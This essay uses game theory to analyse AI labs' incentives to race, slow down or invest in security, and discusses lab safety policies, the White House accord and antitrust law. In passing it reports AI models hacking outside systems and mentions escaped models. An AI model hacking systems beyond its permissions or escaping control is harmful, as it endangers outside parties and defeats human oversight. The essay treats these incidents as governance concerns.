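Verification matters so much for a slowdown because a developer that slows down wants to know that its rivals are slowing too. It doesn't need that assurance to secure its servers, because the protection is useful whatever its rivals do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps explain this difference and show where it doesn't hold.

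### Two labs and three decisions

Suppose two equally capable labs must each decide whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's. The numbers are invented.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 2, 2 | −4, 3 |
| **Lab A races** | 3, −4 | 0, 0 |

Suppose two AI labs, A and B, face the same payoffs and must each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by slowing. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and loses 4 by slowing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 0, when each would have got 2 if both had slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both labs would gain from a rule that bound them equally, so a lab can sincerely ask for such a rule while refusing to slow down without it.

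Deciding whether to invest in security against ordinary criminals is easier. If that security costs a lab 1 unit and protects property worth 3 units, the lab gains 2 whether or not its rival does the same.

Labs have less incentive to install guardrails, because most of the benefit goes to other people. If guardrails cost a lab 1, earn it 0.5 through a better reputation, and save the public 5 in harm, society gains 4.5 overall but the lab loses 0.5. A lab that cares only about its own payoff will skip them unless something makes up the difference. A regulator could fine labs that have no guardrails, or customers could refuse to buy from them. Courts could also make labs pay for the harm their models do. Here, a lab would install guardrails if it expected to pay for more than a tenth of the harm they would prevent.

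### When a lab won't pay for security

When the thief is a state, a lab may have too little reason to pay for security that would benefit its country. The lab can go on selling a model after it has been copied, but the country may lose a military advantage. Suppose protection against a state would cost the lab 5, save it 3 and save the rest of the country 20. The country as a whole would gain 18, but the lab would lose 2, so it wouldn't pay for the protection on its own. This example is realistic, given Nevo's estimate that full-scale level five facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

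One lab's security may also achieve little if its rival is careless, because a spy who can't get into the first lab can steal a similar model from the second. Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem for this reason, writing that the social value of one developer's protections falls significantly if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them.

A lab that adopts security measures that delay its next model is partly choosing to slow down. If the basic protection that costs 1 also delayed the lab enough to cause half the loss from slowing alone, the lab would lose 1 + 2 = 3 in total and gain nothing from the protection. Aschenbrenner called this situation a tragedy of the commons.

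### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects caution when several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so caution puts a team at a disadvantage. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

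Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. The simplest case has n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

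s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or teams choose full safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because differences in skill then matter more than cutting corners.

The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2, worked out from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
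|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When every team knows the others' capabilities, a leader with a close rival cuts its safety to stay in front, though a leader that is far ahead can be careful. The race is always at least as safe when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But if both μ and enmity are low, the race can be safer when teams know everyone's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

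Extra teams generally make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 10 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only the weaker teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

### What happens when labs can watch each other?

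The result about information suggests that Anthropic did the world a favour by removing so much from METR's public report. Later models make that doubtful. In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two competitors' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

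e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99% chance when m is 10. They found that public information is safer than private information except when the race is highly decisive. Some competitors then learn that they are far apart and stop competing so hard, which outweighs the danger from those who learn that they are close.

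Both models allow each competitor only one decision, but real companies can slow down, see what their rivals do and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any time. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capabilities exceed a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. When the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing can be stable, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do. When the risk is high enough, pacing can still be stable but constant racing can't. Companies might therefore slow down without a law if they think the risk is high enough.

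*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which competitors deploy dangerous AI too early, even when they expect the result to be worse than nothing. These competitors choose when to deploy, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep adjusting their speed. Which model is more realistic depends partly on whether a company that falls behind would still have time to respond.

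Fudenberg and Koh also found that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while. The payoffs in the first table show why. Suppose the two labs face the same choice every month, and the race will last 12 months on average but nobody knows when it will end. If both keep slowing, each can expect a total of 24. A lab that secretly races gets 3 a month until its rival notices and starts racing too, and then gets nothing. If it is caught after one month, it gets only 3 in total. To do better than 24, it would have to stay hidden for more than a year. If labs can detect racing quickly, they can therefore rely much less on trust. But Anthropic used Mythos for 15 weeks before releasing it publicly, which shows that useful capabilities can stay inside a company for months.

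*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but increased the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Players took about as many risks when this chance could reach 90% as when it was capped at 60%. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The last two findings are exploratory, and the players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment is weak evidence of how executives would treat a danger to everyone. It does suggest that increasing a risk may change behaviour less than making the race feel less close.

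### How much can one lab achieve alone?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified the difference between one lab's restraint and a rule for all labs. In his main example, three labs progress from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, they spend half their compute on research into stronger models and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they chose the same share of compute for every lab to serve their joint interests, they would spend almost nothing on that research and take 69 months.

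| What the labs do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three race | 75% |
| One nearly stops research on stronger models, and the others respond | 57% |
| All spend 25% of their compute on safety, with no limit on speed | 54% |
| All follow the common rule | 6% |

In the second row, the other labs cut their research share from 50% to 35%. They cut less than the cautious lab does, so its sacrifice achieves about 27% of what the common rule would.

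These figures are illustrative, since Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, a much smaller gain. He also assumed how fast racing labs go and then set the strength of competition to produce that speed, so the model can't show that competition makes real companies hurry. It does show that if competition is that strong, one company can't reduce the total risk much by slowing down.

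### Promises that depend on rivals

If the assumed payoffs are roughly right, we should expect companies to promise security measures that burden them little regardless of what rivals do, and to make more burdensome promises only on the condition that rivals act similarly. Their written policies mostly fit this pattern.

OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 safety policy that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism. Google DeepMind wrote in early 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Such clauses could help cooperation if they made each company hesitate to lower its standards. But if every company had one, a single careless release could weaken safeguards across the industry.

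Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its general promise to pause. Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research.

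Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some of its commitments apply only when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are following those recommendations.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep at least its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that neither misuse nor theft will make a catastrophe much more likely |
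| Replace the rare experts needed to design new ones | Apply protections at least that strong to more uses | Security at roughly RAND's level four |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Ambitious research projects on security, and full logs of important development work | Security at roughly level four, and controls that even the chief executive can't get around |

Security against non-state thieves is in the middle column, as expected from the payoffs. Level four security, meant to stop most state hackers, appears only in the right column. Anthropic also writes that developers who joined a credible safety agreement would no longer need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. Cooperation and security could therefore make each other easier.

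The guardrails fit the example above less well. ASL-3 includes filters against misuse, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists these among the protections that Anthropic promises regardless of what its competitors do. A lab with the payoffs in the example would not make that promise. Anthropic may gain more from its reputation than the example assumes, it may fear lawsuits, or it may care about the harm itself. The Chinese company Moonshot also gave up some of its newest model's hacking ability, though no rival had agreed to do the same.

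The training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are exceptions too, since neither company waited for the other to agree. The loss of 4 in the example applies to a lab that slows down generally while its rival races. If delaying one training run by six weeks sets back long-term progress by only a few days, a company can accept the delay even if its rivals don't delay.

### What employees and companies have signed

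The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which every company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". The signers therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, rather than asking their own employers to slow down first.

The day after the statement was published, thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and noted endorsements from both OpenAI and Anthropic. An early tally, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. The signers included Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. thezvi noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing. A common rule that left out one strong competitor would put the others back under the same competitive pressure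 as before. Signing also required little of developers, because the statement asked only for preparations.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, involved firmer promises about safety. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

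1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord includes no penalties and no limit on speed. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also doesn't set up a common auditor or testing method, so each company can pick its own. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law.

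Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. His third row is a generous estimate of the effect of audits, in which they lead every lab to spend five times as much of its compute on safety. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%, far less than it would fall if speed were limited. The accord could still cause some delay if an auditor found a serious problem and the company stopped work to fix it.

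The companies have thus agreed to audits but not to a limit on speed. The payoffs explain this well, but so does politics, since any limit in the accord would have needed the American government's backing.

### The American and Chinese responses

Trump has resisted calls for new safety rules and wants AI companies to police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on the day of the accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. He called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

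Self-policing works best for safeguards that bring in enough business to cover their cost. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the gathering that "trust and innovation are not in conflict", which is true of a safeguard that wins customers but less convincing for one that mostly benefits people who aren't customers. Basu notes that The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

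The United States has agreed with China on communication but not on the speed of AI development. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and towards further cooperation. A hotline can help both governments respond to an escaped model without either giving up any progress.

China trails the United States, and at the current gap it has less reason to accept a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh describe a form of pacing in which the follower always races until it catches up. The leader pauses once it is far enough above the safety threshold, and waits for safety research or the follower to catch up. They think their results might also apply to competition between the two countries. If China behaved like the follower, the United States could pace itself only by letting its lead shrink. Amodei wants to negotiate with China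 while keeping export controls, which would preserve the lead but would mean asking China to stay behind.

### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei believes competition can also push companies towards safety, through what he calls a race to the top. In this race, a company adopts a responsible practice and shows that it works. The practice helps the company attract staff, customers or favourable coverage, so its rivals copy it.

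His main evidence comes from recruitment. Many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has pursued joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this.

This mechanism could change the decision about guardrails. In the example, a lab needs only another 0.5 from grateful staff or customers to break even on them. A lab that slowed down while its rival raced would need a reward of more than 4, which recruitment seems unlikely to provide. A race to the top should therefore spread filters, tests and audits much more easily than long pauses.

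Events in 2026 give the idea some support. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and later that month six companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On the day Anthropic explained its training delay, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step. But the wave of hacking incidents that summer put pressure on all the companies at once, so it is hard to tell how much they were copying Anthropic.

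Some evidence suggests that competition can also weaken rules. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause after its rivals had gone more than two years without matching it. Competitors have used the strictness of its biological safeguards in their sales pitches, which is a race to the bottom for customers. Amodei's recruitment story is his own recollection, and it includes no figures or comparison with practices that nobody copied. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han suggests that imitation works in both directions, since players were more likely to switch to the safe option after an opponent chose it.

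Amodei also admits that although the race to the top works best for the leading company, staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Whether Anthropic has reduced the total risk depends on which effect has been larger, and nobody can observe what the industry would have looked like without it.

### Do costly rules shut out small developers?

A safety rule can also help the companies that already lead. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow, who warn that government intervention in AI could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A large company can spread the cost of compliance over far more revenue. RAND's minimum security team for level three, for example, would be 5% of the staff at a company of 1,000 but 40% at a start-up of 60.

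Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. California's SB 53 exempts them from its heaviest duties, and Amodei's proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Such exemptions become harder to defend if better methods let a small company build a dangerous model cheaply.

Open-weight developers face a more basic conflict, because a company can't protect its weights from theft once it publishes them or keep a filter on a model that other people run. A rule that required either measure for every model above some level of capability would ban open-weight release of those models, however much the developer spent. The European code of practice avoids part of this conflict by ending the duty to protect weights once a company publishes them.

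*Racing to the Precipice* models a race to build AI and finds that fewer teams usually means less danger. A rule that drove out small developers could therefore make the race safer, even if it was unfair. But customers would face higher prices and less choice, and a few companies would hold more power.

Gan found that labs could reach the same safety if every lab published all its findings about capabilities at once. No lab could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Protecting research secrets has the opposite effect, because it preserves the lead that the labs are racing to win. Peter Jordan's worry that good security might speed up development rests on similar reasoning. But Gan notes that real open releases come late, leave some research private and help foreign rivals. A country that relied on open publication could therefore lose its lead without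 getting the slowdown.

### Could an agreement to slow down be illegal?

Even companies that want to slow down together may hesitate to discuss it, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, such as agreements to fix prices or limit production. A promise among the leading AI companies to delay better models might look like such an agreement, whatever its purpose.

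Safety standards carry less antitrust risk. Under Justice Department guidance, qualifying research ventures and work on standards get a "rule of reason" review, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks regulators could distinguish limits on research speed from agreements about prices or output, though he doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless. In his model, a common pace leaves more compute for customers at each level of capability but makes them wait longer for better models, so customers could gain or lose overall. He also cites a law firm's warning that even the regular meetings planned under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

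Antitrust law rarely hinders security, because a company can secure its own weights without consulting rivals. Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle to Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's proposal, which relies on standards that companies agree among themselves, than to Amodei's call for legislation. Companies would not have to agree on a pace if a law set one.
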